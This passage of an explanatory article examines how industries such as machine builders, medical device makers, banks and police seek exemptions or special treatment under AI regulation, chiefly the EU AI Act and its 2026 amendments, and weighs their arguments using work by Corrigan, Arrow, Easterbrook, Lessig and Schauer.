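# Claims that a sector needs special treatment in AI regulation

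## What do sectors ask for when they say they are special?

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) with two kinds of law. General rules, also called horizontal rules, apply to AI in every sector. The best-known is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Sector-specific rules, such as medical device law, cover one industry or profession. When lawmakers write a general rule, some industries and professions argue that they should be exempt or need rules of their own. Defence ministries, police forces, banks, machine builders, hospitals and lawyers have all made such claims.

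In the spring of 2026, two industries made almost the same request of EU lawmakers, who were negotiating amendments to the AI Act in a trilogue, the closed talks in which the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission settle the text of an EU law. VDMA, the association of German machine builders, wrote that the EU's Machinery Regulation "needs to be moved" from one list in the Act's first annex to another. MedTech Europe, which represents makers of medical devices, wanted the same move for the device laws. The change would remove the Act's direct duties from their products and leave any AI duties to each industry's own safety law, which both industries said was already strict enough. For example, Olbrechts (2026) argued in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* that a company selling AI software that helps pathologists detect cancer must already prove clinical validity and monitor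 the product after sale, so a second procedure for the AI part would add no useful safety check. The machine builders got their move, but the device makers did not, as MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) reported with some bitterness on the morning of the deal.

### Five forms of special treatment

Requests like these differ mainly in how much of the general rule they would take away. From the strongest to the weakest, with an example of each:

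1. Full exclusion. The AI Act does not apply to AI that people sell or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.
2. Removal of one use. Since July 2026, AI that only makes a product more convenient to use no longer counts as a safety component, which keeps it out of the Act's strictest class.
3. Compliance with sector law counted as compliance with the general rule. The Commission may switch off one of the Act's duties for, say, lifts, if lift law already protects people at least as well.
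4. The sector's own regulator as enforcer. In 2022 a draft opinion for the European Parliament's transport committee called for sector-specific oversight of AI in aviation.
5. Later deadlines. BVMed's *Simplification* (2025), a paper from the German medical technology association, asked for at least 24 more months.

Any of these exemptions can be drawn widely or narrowly, and the drafting often matters more than the form. An exclusion, for example, can be entity-level, excusing a whole firm because of what kind of firm it is, or use-level, excusing only a particular activity or kind of data. The AI Act's defence exclusion is use-level. It applies "regardless of the type of entity" but only for exclusively military, defence or security purposes, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The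 Act therefore still covers a missile manufacturer's use of AI to sort job applications. Several American state privacy laws have entity-level exemptions that excuse banks outright, because a federal financial privacy law already binds them.

Exempting a single use can be the most valuable request of all if the use is common enough. VDMA asked lawmakers to narrow the term "safety component" to leave out parts a machine needs to function, which would have exempted a good deal of control software. Lawmakers were more cautious. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act that July, excludes AI that serves only non-safety purposes such as user assistance, performance optimisation or quality control, but still covers any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. Software that tunes a packaging line to save electricity is excluded unless a fault in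 it could crush someone's hand. Hard cases will probably depend mostly on whether a failure would be dangerous.

VDMA also got less than it asked for on counting sector law as compliance. Its draft clause would have disapplied the AI Act wherever a more specific product law covered the same risks, even if that law covered them badly. The clause that lawmakers adopted lets the Commission limit a duty only where the product law gives an equivalent or higher level of protection, and only if overall protection does not fall. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the systems and duties concerned in delegated acts, which are measures that supplement or amend parts of an EU law under a power given in that law.

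A later deadline leaves every duty in place, but products that reach the market during the delay can escape those duties more or less permanently. Under Article 111 of the Act, the duties for high-risk systems apply to a system already on the market at the start date only if its maker later changes the design significantly (systems meant for public authorities get a fixed date instead). BVMed asked for a delay of 24 months and got 12 months. Donawa's *MedTech Europe disappointed with EC conclusion on AI Act* (2026), a consultancy's news item, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those inside products. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027.

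### Requests for stricter rules

Some people in a sector want more regulation of it. DIGITALEUROPE's *Q&A* (2026), a technology industry association's reply to critics of the move between lists, names those critics. The German Trade Union Confederation had warned that workers who share a floor with machines would lose the Act's protection. An open letter from 32 organisations, including European consumer, doctors' and hospital federations, made the same complaint on behalf of consumers and patients. The people who build medical devices and many of the people who use them therefore took opposite sides, so healthcare as a whole did not ask for anything. In July, the German Medical Association (2026) was still pointing out that a separate Commission proposal, to revise the device law itself, would exempt AI devices from most of the Act.

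A general law can also include stricter treatment for particular sectors. The AI Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools but not in every setting, and Article 2(11) lets EU countries keep or pass AI laws that protect workers better than the Act does. The European Parliament's *Draft Opinion of the Committee on Transport and Tourism* (2022), by the Maltese member Josianne Cutajar, proposed both that transport law should prevail over the AI Act and that the Act should protect transport workers whom digital platforms manage by algorithm. The two proposals are consistent because vehicle safety already had an extensive body of law, while algorithmic management had very little.

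Whether a request is sound or a case of regulatory capture depends on details of this sort. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry's own actions shift regulation away from the public interest and towards that industry. In Europe, the details come from the structure of the AI Act.

### How the AI Act sorts AI systems

The Act regulates AI according to its risk and bans the riskiest practices. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, and real-time remote biometric identification by police in public places. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth, added by the 2026 amendments, covers systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material and takes effect in December 2026.

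Most sectors fight over the high-risk class, which is the tier below the bans. The Act subjects high-risk systems to its fullest set of duties because of what they are used for, and a system can enter the class by two routes.

One way AI can be high-risk under the Act is through the EU product safety laws listed in Annex I. Ahmadi and Haas (2026) explain, for machines and robots, that the AI must be a safety component of a product covered by one of those laws, or be such a product itself, and that the product must also require a conformity assessment by a third party. A conformity assessment shows that a product meets the legal requirements. The third party is usually a notified body, a private organisation that a government has designated to check products against EU safety law. An AI feature in a simple product that its maker may certify alone is therefore not high-risk on this route.

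AI can also be high-risk because of how it is used, whatever it is built into. Annex III lists these uses, which include scoring exams, sorting job applications, judging creditworthiness, and various tasks in policing, border control and the courts. A provider (the Act's word for whoever develops a system and puts it on the market) can avoid this classification by showing that its system poses no significant risk, but it must document that assessment and register the system in an EU database.

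The routes are independent, so an industry that is no longer high-risk by one may still be high-risk by the other. Bitkom's *Medical devices and in vitro diagnostics* (2026), a paper from the German digital industry association, supported moving device law to the other list but warned that some devices might still be high-risk through Annex III, which would undermine the reform. Software that ranks emergency patients by urgency is an obvious candidate, because Annex III names emergency triage.

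Once a system is in the class, Articles 9 to 15 and Article 17 set out the main duties. For software that flags possible tumours on scans they come to roughly this:

| Article | Duty | For tumour-detection software |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Manage risks throughout the system's life | Estimate the harm from missed tumours and false alarms, and reduce it |
| 10 | Use suitable data | Train and test on scans that resemble the patients and scanners it will meet |
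| 11 | Keep technical documentation | Describe the design and the test results for the authorities |
| 12 | Log events automatically | Record the software's operation so that someone can trace an error |
| 13 | Inform the user | Tell radiologists how accurate it is and where it does poorly |
| 14 | Allow human oversight | Let a radiologist overrule or switch off the software |
| 15 | Be accurate, robust and secure | Keep performing on poor images, and resist tampering |
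| 17 | Run a quality management system | Have written procedures for design, testing and complaints |

Device manufacturers already manage risks and keep technical files under device law, so much of the table would be familiar to them. Articles 10 and 14 are more specific to AI. An industry's claim that the Act duplicates its own law may therefore be true of some rows but not others.

### Section A and Section B

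The 2026 requests were about which of the two sections of *Annex I* of the European Union's AI Act a law belongs in. When lawmakers enacted the annex in 2024, Section A listed twelve laws, covering subjects such as machinery, toys, lifts, radio equipment, medical devices and in vitro diagnostics. Section B listed eight laws, all on transport, covering civil aviation, cars, motorcycles, tractors, railways and ship equipment.

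For a product under Section A, the AI Act's high-risk duties apply directly, alongside the product law. Under Article 43(3), the manufacturer follows the assessment procedure in its own product law, and the AI requirements become part of that assessment. DIGITALEUROPE overstates the problem when it describes manufacturers as running two separate procedures that "cannot be merged into one", since it acknowledges later in the same document that one notified body may cover both. The rest of its complaint is still serious, because overlapping requirements apply in full under both laws and many notified bodies do not yet have the extra designation they need to check the AI part.

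A product under Section B can also be high-risk, but almost nothing in the Act beyond that classification applies to it. The provisions that do apply mostly amend the sector laws, requiring the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it next writes detailed rules under them. The European Union's *Recital 49* adds that the Commission should do so without interfering with each sector's existing governance, conformity assessment and enforcement authorities. A car maker therefore answers to the vehicle approval authority under vehicle law, and owes no AI Act duty on data or human oversight until the Commission writes one into that law. The 2024 Act set no date for this. The preamble to the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), still refers only to the sector laws taking up the requirements "in due course".

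This is why the two sides could describe one proposal in opposite terms. Critics called the move to Section B a "sector exit", and TÜV AI.Lab, a German testing group, found that 11 of the 12 laws in Section A contained no AI-specific requirements. DIGITALEUROPE replied that no product would leave the Act's scope and that the duties would arrive through another channel. DIGITALEUROPE is right about the classification, but the critics are right that the move leaves a gap in which the old duties have gone and the new ones do not exist yet. The length of that gap is up to the Commission.

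Transport was in Section B from the Commission's first proposal in 2021, for two reasons. The first is legal technique. EU law regulates products in an older and a newer style. In the newer style, which dates from 1985 and which lawmakers overhauled in 2008 as the New Legislative Framework, a law sets broad safety aims, technical standards fill in the detail, and the manufacturer shows conformity, with or without a notified body. Toys, lifts and medical devices are regulated this way. The AI Act follows the same style, so its duties fit into their procedures fairly easily. Cars, trains and aircraft come under the older style, in which the law itself contains detailed technical requirements and an authority approves the design before sale. Those procedures had no ready place for a second set of duties.

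The second reason is that much transport regulation is international. Ships and aircraft cross borders, and the EU cannot rewrite the agreed standards alone. Cutajar's draft opinion relied heavily on this point, noting that work on global norms for AI safety was already under way in each branch of transport. She also wanted the recital to state explicitly that transport law should prevail, but lawmakers left that sentence out.

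The law on ship equipment follows the newer style, which on technique alone would have put it in Section A, but it went into Section B because international standards for ships are mandatory. DIGITALEUROPE cites it as a precedent, arguing that if one law of the newer style can sit in Section B, the rest can too. The precedent is weaker than it sounds, because the standards that machine builders and device makers use to show conformity are voluntary, and the EU can change its requirements for either industry without anyone's permission.

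### The American arrangement

The United States, by contrast, has no general federal AI law as of December 2026. Federal agencies apply existing statutes to AI in their own fields. The Food and Drug Administration reviews diagnostic software under the law it uses for other medical devices, and bank supervisors examine lenders' credit models as part of ordinary supervision. An employer that screens applicants with an algorithm is liable for discrimination under the same civil rights statute as one that screens them by hand. The Federal Trade Commission comes closest to being a general regulator. It pursues unfair or deceptive practices across most of the economy, though banks and some other businesses are outside its jurisdiction.

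Some states have passed their own AI laws. Illinois regulates AI in hiring. Colorado passed a law in 2024 on high-risk AI in eight areas, including lending, insurance, health care and legal services, but postponed it before it took effect. A December 2025 executive order required the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute.

American industries that call themselves special therefore usually ask for something different than their European counterparts do. There is no general federal AI statute to escape, so in Washington they generally ask to stay under a familiar agency and an old statute. In the states, where legislatures consider general AI and privacy bills, they ask for exemptions on the ground that a federal agency already oversees them.

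## What reasons do they give, and what would have to be true?

Industries that ask for special treatment give similar reasons in Brussels, Washington and the American states. They claim that the law already regulates them, that only their own regulator has the expertise, that openness would expose secrets, that delay would cause deaths or lose money, and that their risks are of a different kind from other industries'. Each reason depends on a factual claim that someone could check. Each also supports only some forms of special treatment, so an industry can have its facts right and still ask for too much.

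### "We are already regulated"

This argument is strongest when it is about duplication. Two laws aimed at the same harm cost more to obey than one, and the same few inspectors have to enforce both. If the older law already prevents the harm as well as the new one would, patients and customers gain nothing from the new law.

A sector's existing law can stand in for AI rules only if it addresses the same harm, protects people at least as well, and is enforced against AI. The clause that EU lawmakers adopted in place of VDMA's draft makes equal protection a legal condition, or equivalence test. Checking whether a sector's law meets these conditions requires comparing it with the AI law duty by duty and examining its enforcement record. The comparison alone can mislead, because a law that requires safe products may cover AI without mentioning it. TÜV AI.Lab's count of 11 product laws without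 AI-specific requirements therefore doesn't settle whether those laws cover AI. It would help more to know whether inspectors working under them have ever rejected a product because its software made bad predictions.

### "Only our own regulator understands us"

An authority that has investigated air crashes for decades knows how aircraft fail, and a new AI office does not. Easterbrook (1996), an American federal judge, made a general version of this point in *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*. He told a conference on internet law that lawyers' beliefs about computers were probably false, and that his own knowledge would be out of date in five years, if not five months. He thought lawyers should therefore hesitate before adapting the law to computer networks. But his warning also applies to sector regulators, many of whom know their industry well but know very little about machine learning.

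This argument assumes that catching the mistakes that matter requires knowledge of the sector. Sometimes it does. Only someone who knows radiology can judge whether the tumours a program misses are the dangerous ones. Other mistakes occur in every sector. A developer who tests a program on the data that trained it will report inflated accuracy, whether the data are scans or loan applications, and a statistician is more likely to notice than a doctor or a banker. One could test the assumption by finding out who discovered past failures and what kind of staff each regulator employs. If the sector's regulator does turn out to be the most expert, that would justify letting it enforce the duty but wouldn't justify dropping the duty.

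### "Openness would expose secrets"

Police forces worry that publishing how their software picks out suspects may teach some suspects to avoid it. Banks have the same worry about fraud detection, and companies of all kinds worry about helping competitors. The argument holds only if the information would reach people who could misuse it and outsiders need that same information to check the system. The second condition often fails. For example, a table of a face recognition system's error rates by ethnic group would help a court or journalist check the system without teaching a burglar anything useful.

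Much of the documentation the AI Act requires also goes to an authority, not the public. Under Article 49, police and border agencies register their high-risk systems in a part of the EU database that the public cannot see. Secrecy can usually be protected by limiting who sees the information.

*The Law of the Horse* (Lessig, 1999), a reply to Easterbrook, offers a principle for drawing that line. Lessig, a law professor, compared two ways for websites to keep children away from pornography. A browser could signal that its user is a minor and reveal nothing else, or adults could carry digital certificates, which might state their name, sex and citizenship as well as their age. Both would keep children out, but he preferred the browser signal because the certificates would also let governments regulate many other things. The same reasoning favours an exemption that hides operational details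 and leaves every other duty in place.

Secrecy also harms people who may not know about it. Lessig's example is a Reagan administration rule that stopped doctors in government-funded family planning clinics from discussing abortion as a method of family planning. Many patients would have taken the silence for their doctor's own advice, so they would not have blamed the government. Similarly, someone the police stop because of a software score may never learn that there was a score to contest.

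### "Delay costs lives or money"

At its strongest, the argument is that a patient who dies while a useful tool awaits approval is as much a victim as one who dies because a bad tool got through, though the first death rarely makes the news. This is a serious argument, but it holds only if the check really does hold products back and the losses from waiting exceed the harm the check prevents.

Whether a check is worthwhile can depend heavily on the second condition, as in this invented example. Suppose that four in five cancer-detection programs work, and that each of these finds 10 extra cancers a month. The fifth has a hidden fault that would lead doctors to miss 300 cancers before anyone noticed. During a six-month check, 48 fewer cancers are detected per program on average (0.8 × 60). If the check catches every fault, it prevents 60 missed cancers per program (0.2 × 300), and the wait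 is worthwhile. If it catches only half of the faults, it prevents 30 and does more harm than good. The useful evidence is how long checks take and how often they find something, and regulators could publish both.

Arrow (1963), in *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care*, noted that licensing, a safeguard defended as a guarantee of minimum quality, also restricts the supply of doctors and raises the price of care. Because only licensed doctors could practise medicine, expensive physicians spent time on tasks that people with much less training could have done.

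If a shortage of inspectors causes the delay, the remedy is more inspectors or a later deadline, and the case for a later deadline lasts only as long as the shortage. The case is more complicated if the delay costs only money, because the company loses that money, while a fault would harm its customers or strangers.

### "Our risks are different in kind"

Every industry differs from the others in some way, so the hard part is deciding which differences should matter to lawmakers. Economists and lawyers argued about this long before anyone proposed an AI law, and the best-known arguments concern banks, medicine and the internet.

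Corrigan (1983) argued in *Are Banks Special?* that banks are special, at a time when money market funds and other competitors were offering similar services. He was then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, part of the American central bank. He gave three features that set banks apart. Only banks offer accounts whose owners can withdraw or transfer the full balance at any moment. Other firms depend on banks for credit when their usual sources are unavailable. And the central bank's monetary policy reaches the economy through the reserves that banks must hold.

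Deposit accounts are the main source of danger. A bank lends for years at a time with money that its depositors can take out today, so it cannot pay everyone at once. It also can't easily sell its loans in a hurry. As a Cato Institute paper explains, a bank's loan officers know things about borrowers that outsiders can't readily verify, so a forced sale may bring in less than the loans are worth and bankrupt the bank. Depositors who fear this have a reason to withdraw before the others do, which is how a run starts.

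Because the government protects banks with deposit insurance and emergency loans, Corrigan argued, they have public responsibilities that other firms lack and may have to accept rules that other firms escape. An industry that claims to be special usually wants nearly the opposite. Corrigan urged policymakers not to give up necessary rules just to help banks win more business. He also examined the complaint that banks were losing ground to competitors, and found that their overall share of the domestic market had held up over three decades.

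Banks are special partly because of that protection, which the law creates. A paper from the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, proposes dropping the debate about whether banks are special and protecting only small individual depositors. If governments did that, some of the grounds for treating banks differently would presumably disappear.

Arrow traced nearly everything unusual about medicine to uncertainty. People cannot predict when they will fall ill, and neither they nor their doctors can be sure that a treatment will work. A patient can't try out an operation beforehand, and knows far less than the surgeon about what it is likely to do. Buyers of most goods, such as coats and cars, don't know how the goods were produced, but they know well enough what the goods will do for them. Arrow thought that licensing, the professional ban on advertising and the expectation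 that doctors put patients before profit had developed largely to compensate for what patients don't know.

Arrow argued that the combination of these features gave medicine a special place, not that any one of them was unique to it. Barbers needed licences too, and people need a defence lawyer as unexpectedly as they need a doctor. He was still wary of drawing policy conclusions. Other fields borrowed his analysis. Savedoff, writing for the World Health Organization forty years later, found 771 citations, in journals on subjects as varied as banking, law and space policy.

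The gap in knowledge that Arrow described between doctor and patient strengthens the case for some duties on AI in hospitals. A radiologist who buys tumour-detection software is in much the same position as Arrow's patient, because she cannot tell how well it works on the people she treats until she has used it on many of them. Duties to test the software properly and to tell her where it does poorly therefore matter more in a hospital than in a business whose customers can judge the product for themselves. The gap has no bearing on other duties, such as protecting the software against tampering.

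Easterbrook was sceptical that subjects like these deserve law of their own. His title came from a remark by Gerhard Casper, a former dean of the University of Chicago's law school, who was proud that the school had no course on the law of the horse. Courts have decided many cases about people selling horses, racing them and being kicked by them, but Easterbrook thought a student who wants to understand those cases should study contracts and torts (the law of civil wrongs), where the principles come from. He saw the internet in the same way, arguing that networks made copying cheaper, which might call for more prosecutors but not for different law. He also feared that interest groups would write the special rules, and mentioned that American copyright law has a special provision for agricultural fairs.

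Applied to AI, his argument suggests that governments don't need a general AI law, because discrimination and product safety law already covers what people do with AI. The American arrangement is close to this. The argument counts equally against separate AI rules for hospitals, banks and lifts, so an industry that cites it against the general law should explain why it doesn't also rule out special treatment for its own sector.

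Lessig thought Easterbrook had missed something, and gave the example of a law against selling pornography to children. The law works fairly well in shops, because a child can't easily pass for an adult, but it fails online, where the seller can't see the buyer. It relied on a fact about shops that nobody had needed to write down. More generally, a field is special with respect to a particular rule when the rule relies on a fact that doesn't hold in that field.

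This test is more precise than asking whether risks differ "in kind", and some claims pass it. A duty to let a person overrule an AI system works only if the person has time to do so. A car's emergency brake acts within a fraction of a second, so lawmakers need another safeguard, such as stricter testing before sale.

Lessig added that lawmakers can change the feature itself. The early internet was anonymous because its designers chose to make it so. Some features that industries present as unavoidable are also choices. A lender may object that nobody can explain its credit model's decisions, but the lender chose that model and could have bought a simpler one. To judge the objection, one would want to know how much less accurate the simpler model is.

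### One rule written two ways

Before anyone can call a sector an exception, someone has to decide what the rule is. Here are two versions of an imaginary rule:

- Any lender that uses AI to decide on loan applications must test it for bias, except banks.
- Any non-bank lender that uses AI to decide on loan applications must test it for bias.

Both versions bind exactly the same companies, but the first sounds like a favour to banks and the second sounds like a rule about some other industry. More generally, the American legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued in *Exceptions* (University of Chicago Law Review, 1991) that an exception is continuous with the rule it qualifies. He sees "no difference between adding an exception to a rule and simply changing it", in a passage quoted in Finkelstein's *When the Rule Swallows the Exception* (2000).

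Lobbyists often seek the effect of an exemption by asking for a narrower definition, which attracts less attention. VDMA, for example, sought much the same result as an exemption for control software when it asked lawmakers to narrow the definition of "safety component". Whether a sector looks exempt also depends on the baseline. American banks are not exempt from a federal AI law, because there isn't one, but they would look exempt if Congress passed a general law and left them out. Lawyers similarly struggle to decide what ordinary law is. According to Ristroph, in *Exceptionalism Everywhere*, American scholars have described tax, family, bankruptcy, immigration and criminal law each as exceptional.

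Finkelstein thinks Schauer goes too far. She argues that if every exception just changes the rule, there are no real exceptions, yet people recognise them all the time. Her example is a sign that forbids entry to all but authorised staff. The words about staff are part of the rule. A doctor who goes in because someone is having a heart attack behind the door is a true exception, and her visit doesn't change the rule.

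The wording can also decide who has to prove what. In *Exceptions in International Law*, Hage, Waltermann and Arosemena argue that lawmakers create exceptions mainly to divide the burden of proof or to avoid bad results. In criminal law, Finkelstein's field, a legislature can define murder as killing other than in self-defence, or it can use a simpler definition and make self-defence a separate defence. The same killings are crimes either way, but under the first wording the prosecutor has to rule out self-defence, and under the second the legislature may leave the accused to prove it. Similarly, the AI Act presumes that a system on the Annex III list is high-risk and makes the provider document any claim that it isn't.

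So wording has real effects, but whether a sector deserves to be left out depends on the purpose of the duty and on whether the sector's special feature is relevant to that purpose.

### Bank runs and biased credit models

Banks might defend their exemption from the imaginary rule by pointing out, correctly, that they are exposed to runs. But a bias test is meant to protect loan applicants. It compares how a credit model treats different groups, for example by checking whether it wrongly turns down reliable borrowers more often if they are women or belong to an ethnic minority. A woman rejected by a faulty model suffers the same harm whether the lender gets its money from depositors or from bond investors. A finance company that takes no deposits faces no run by depositors, but it may use the same model on the same applicants. Exempting only the bank would leave its applicants without the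 protection that the finance company's applicants get, for a reason that has nothing to do with either group.

In his essay, Corrigan defined a bank entirely by its deposits and wrote that "there is nothing unique or special" about the lending side taken by itself. This weakens the industry's case on this point, though its representatives might expect the essay to help them.

Banks have a better reply, which is that a duty to test for bias could lead to worse lending. Corrigan also believed that runs usually begin with doubts about the quality of a bank's loans, and he wanted credit decisions to be rigorous and impartial. (By impartial he meant free of conflicts of interest, such as lending to a company that owns the bank, and he was not writing about discrimination.) Worse lending would therefore affect what makes banks special. But a test changes no loans by itself, and only what the bank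 does afterwards could affect its losses. That could raise or lower them, since a model that underrates reliable borrowers also loses good business. A bank that believes the effect is harmful could compare default rates before and after it corrected the model. The effect would have to be large to threaten the bank's solvency, and even then lawmakers could change what banks must do about the results without excusing them from the test.

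Banks' exposure to runs would be a much better argument against a different duty, such as a general rule that every company must immediately tell the public about serious AI failures. If a bank announced on a Friday afternoon that its credit model had been wrong for a year, depositors might be rushing to withdraw their money by Monday, even if the losses were small. A sensible exemption would let the bank tell its supervisor first and the public later. It would change only the timing of the announcement, and the bank would still have to test its credit model like any other lender.

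## How much does an edge case prove?

An edge case is a rare situation in which a rule that usually works seems to give a bad result, such as when a bank finds a fault in its credit model on a Friday and could face a run by Monday. People who want exemptions like to cite edge cases because an audience remembers one good example better than a duty-by-duty comparison of two laws. In the best-known example from the making of the AI Act, politicians who sided with the police argued that officers should be able to use live facial recognition to search for an abducted child, and that a complete ban would prevent this.

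Live facial recognition compares passers-by with a list of wanted people. Software converts each face on camera into a set of numbers, measures how close those numbers are to the ones for each person on the list, and alerts an officer if the match is close enough. The Act calls this real-time remote biometric identification. Police can also run the same kind of software on recorded footage, a use the Act regulates separately and less strictly.

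### The police exceptions from 2021 to 2024

In 2021, the European Commission proposed banning police from using live identification in places open to the public, with exceptions for finding victims, preventing threats and locating suspects. The Commission argued in the preamble that live identification could affect the private lives of much of the population and deter people from demonstrating, and that police would have little chance to check a match before acting on it.

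*AI Act proposal* (Gross, 2021), a Commission official's slide presentation to national governments, gives an example for each exception. In the first, police need to find a kidnapped child quickly. In the second, there are credible signs of an attack on a football match, so police switch on the system at a few places some hours beforehand. In the third, a wanted murderer is on the train from Madrid to Barcelona, so police scan faces at the station for a limited time.

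The exceptions covered much more than the kidnappings and terrorist attacks in these stories. Another set of slides, the European Commission's *Rules on biometrics in the AI proposal*, gives two sympathetic examples. The exception for victims could include missing people whenever police could not rule out a crime, and the exception for threats to life could include vulnerable missing people who urgently needed medication.

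The European Parliament wanted a full ban. In May 2023 its committees rejected an attempt by the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) to restore the exceptions. The EPP had won a compromise that would let police search recorded footage with a court's permission, according to Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on 'AI Act', EPP lobbying*, but it surprised the other groups by trying again in the full Parliament that June. The exception for missing people lost by 300 votes to 268, according to The Irish Times' *Battle over facial recognition as EU makes groundbreaking AI law* (2023), which begins with a missing child. Brussels Signal (2023) gave a different count for the EPP's amendments, 327 to 233. Parliament then adopted its position on the whole Act by 499 votes to 28.

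The Hawaii Tribune-Herald (2023) reported that national governments had already agreed among themselves to allow some police use, and that several considered this non-negotiable. By November, Parliament was considering limited police use in exchange for concessions elsewhere, according to Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions*. The exceptions returned in the deal reached in December 2023 after three days of talks. They were partly the result of bargaining, so their presence in the final text doesn't show that lawmakers found the case of the abducted child convincing.

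| Exception | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims | Specific potential victims of crime, including missing children | None | Specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and missing persons |
| Threats | A specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or safety, or a terrorist attack | None | The same threats to life or safety, or a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable |
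| Suspects | 32 offences, if the maximum sentence is at least three years | Recorded footage only, for serious crimes and with a court's permission | 16 offences, if the maximum sentence is at least four years |

The final Act is stricter than the proposal about suspects but looser about missing people. Its wording no longer requires any link to a crime, so it also covers adults who left home by choice, including a woman whose violent husband has reported her missing. A court would still have to find the search necessary and proportionate.

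### The safeguards

The final text, in the version that Osborne Clarke marked up, attaches these conditions to all three exceptions:

- Police may use the exceptions only in countries that have passed a law allowing them. A country may allow only some of them, or none.
- Police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a specific person they are looking for, within limits on time, place and the people concerned.
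- Police must weigh the harm they expect if they don't use the system against the effect on the rights of everyone concerned.
- Police must first assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in the EU database. In an emergency they may register it late.
- A court or an independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency police may start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If the request fails, they must stop at once and delete the data and results.
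- Nobody may take a decision that harms a person's legal position on the basis of the system's output alone.
- Police must report each use to two supervisory authorities, which send yearly figures to the Commission. The Commission must publish a yearly report.

The emergency provision is narrower than it looks. It applies only where police could not realistically have obtained approval first, according to the Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 35*. The 2021 proposal allowed police to request approval during or after the use and set no deadline for doing so.

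Other limits are weaker. The ban covers police use but not the sale of the equipment. The Act's definition of "real-time" includes short delays, so that police can't escape the ban by waiting a minute before running the search, but it doesn't define "short". An intelligence service hunting a terrorist may not need an exception, because the Act excludes national security.

### The case for police use and the reply

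Supporters of police use argued that in some emergencies the harm from a ban is certain and severe, while a few hours of scanning intrudes only slightly on each passer-by. The EPP's leader, Manfred Weber, cited missing people and terrorists, and Commission representatives echoed him. His colleague Geoffroy Didier accused the other groups of putting ideology ahead of safety. Supporters could also point out that the use they wanted was limited, since the Commission's exceptions already required approval from a court or independent authority.

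Their opponents replied that police can't look for one face without scanning everyone else's. Amnesty International (2023) said that no technical or other fix could make remote biometric identification compatible with human rights law. On that view a court order doesn't help, because it concerns the wanted person, while the intrusion affects the crowd. Petar Vitanov, a Bulgarian social democrat, told Parliament that people who wanted to hide would succeed and that "innocent people will pay the price". An abductor can keep a child indoors or change the child's appearance, but commuters can't practically avoid the cameras at their station.

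The number of innocent people the system stops depends heavily on the length of the list. Suppose, for illustration, that 50,000 people pass through a station in a day, and that the software has a 1 in 100,000 chance of mistaking a given passer-by for a given person on the list. If police are looking for a single child, they should expect a false alarm every other day. If the list contains 1,000 suspects, they should expect 500 a day. The example of the child therefore does little to justify searching for a long list of suspects, even though the cameras and software are the same, so the limit to a specific person is probably the most important safeguard.

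Readers of the final text disagreed about how much it prohibits. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the exceptions as narrow. Biometric Update's *EU lawmaker AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an attack* reported that Svenja Hahn, a liberal member of the European Parliament, called the text an "attack on civil rights". The law professor Douwe Korff wrote that the Act prohibits live identification only "in principle". Much depends on each country's own law, because some governments may draft the exceptions more narrowly than others.

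### Rules and standards

Lawyers call a rule over-inclusive if it applies to cases that its purpose doesn't cover. A motorway speed limit is meant to prevent crashes, but it also applies to a careful driver on an empty road. The same rule can be under-inclusive, because it lets people drive too fast in fog as long as they stay under the limit. Any rule simple enough to follow will have some of both faults, so finding an over-inclusive case doesn't by itself show that the rule is bad.

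Lawmakers could instead tell people to drive at a reasonable speed and leave judges to decide what was reasonable. Lawyers call this a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, an economic analysis, Kaplow (1992) distinguished rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, whereas a judge decides what a standard requires afterwards.

Because of this timing, rules usually take more work to write, since someone has to work out the right answer in advance. Standards usually take more work to use, because everyone who wants to comply has to predict what a judge will think, and the judge then has to consider each case. People also tend to follow a rule more closely if they can easily find out what it requires. Rules therefore suit conduct that is common and fairly uniform, because lawmakers do the work once, while standards suit conduct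 that is rare and varied.

Kaplow also treated the choice between rules and standards as separate from the choice between simple and complex law. A rule can be very detailed, so lawmakers who find that their rule covers cases it shouldn't can add a detailed exception instead of a vague one.

The police provisions combine rules with a standard. The list of 16 offences and the four-year threshold are rules that a police officer can check in a minute. "Necessary and proportionate" is a standard, but a court normally applies it before the cameras go on. This causes a delay that an ordinary standard doesn't. The 24-hour provision reduces the delay in emergencies. The advantage is that police know whether a search is allowed before they act, and a mistaken request harms nobody if the court refuses it. A court can review a few searches a year but not every credit decision a bank makes, so sectors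 with millions of routine decisions need more detailed rules.

### Why vivid cases mislead

A rule applies to a whole class of cases, most of them in the future, so its author has to estimate what that class will look like. Schauer (2006), in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?*, argued that this is harder with one real case in view. He was writing about judges in common law countries, who make rules while deciding disputes. The judge knows that the case in front of her may be unusual, but she tends to treat it as typical because it is there. Schauer thought a real dispute might therefore do more to distort the rule than to improve it, although lawyers traditionally count it as a strength that the dispute shows the judge what a rule does to actual people.

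The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a tendency called the availability heuristic. Someone buying insurance the week after a hurricane will overestimate the chance of another in the next ten years.

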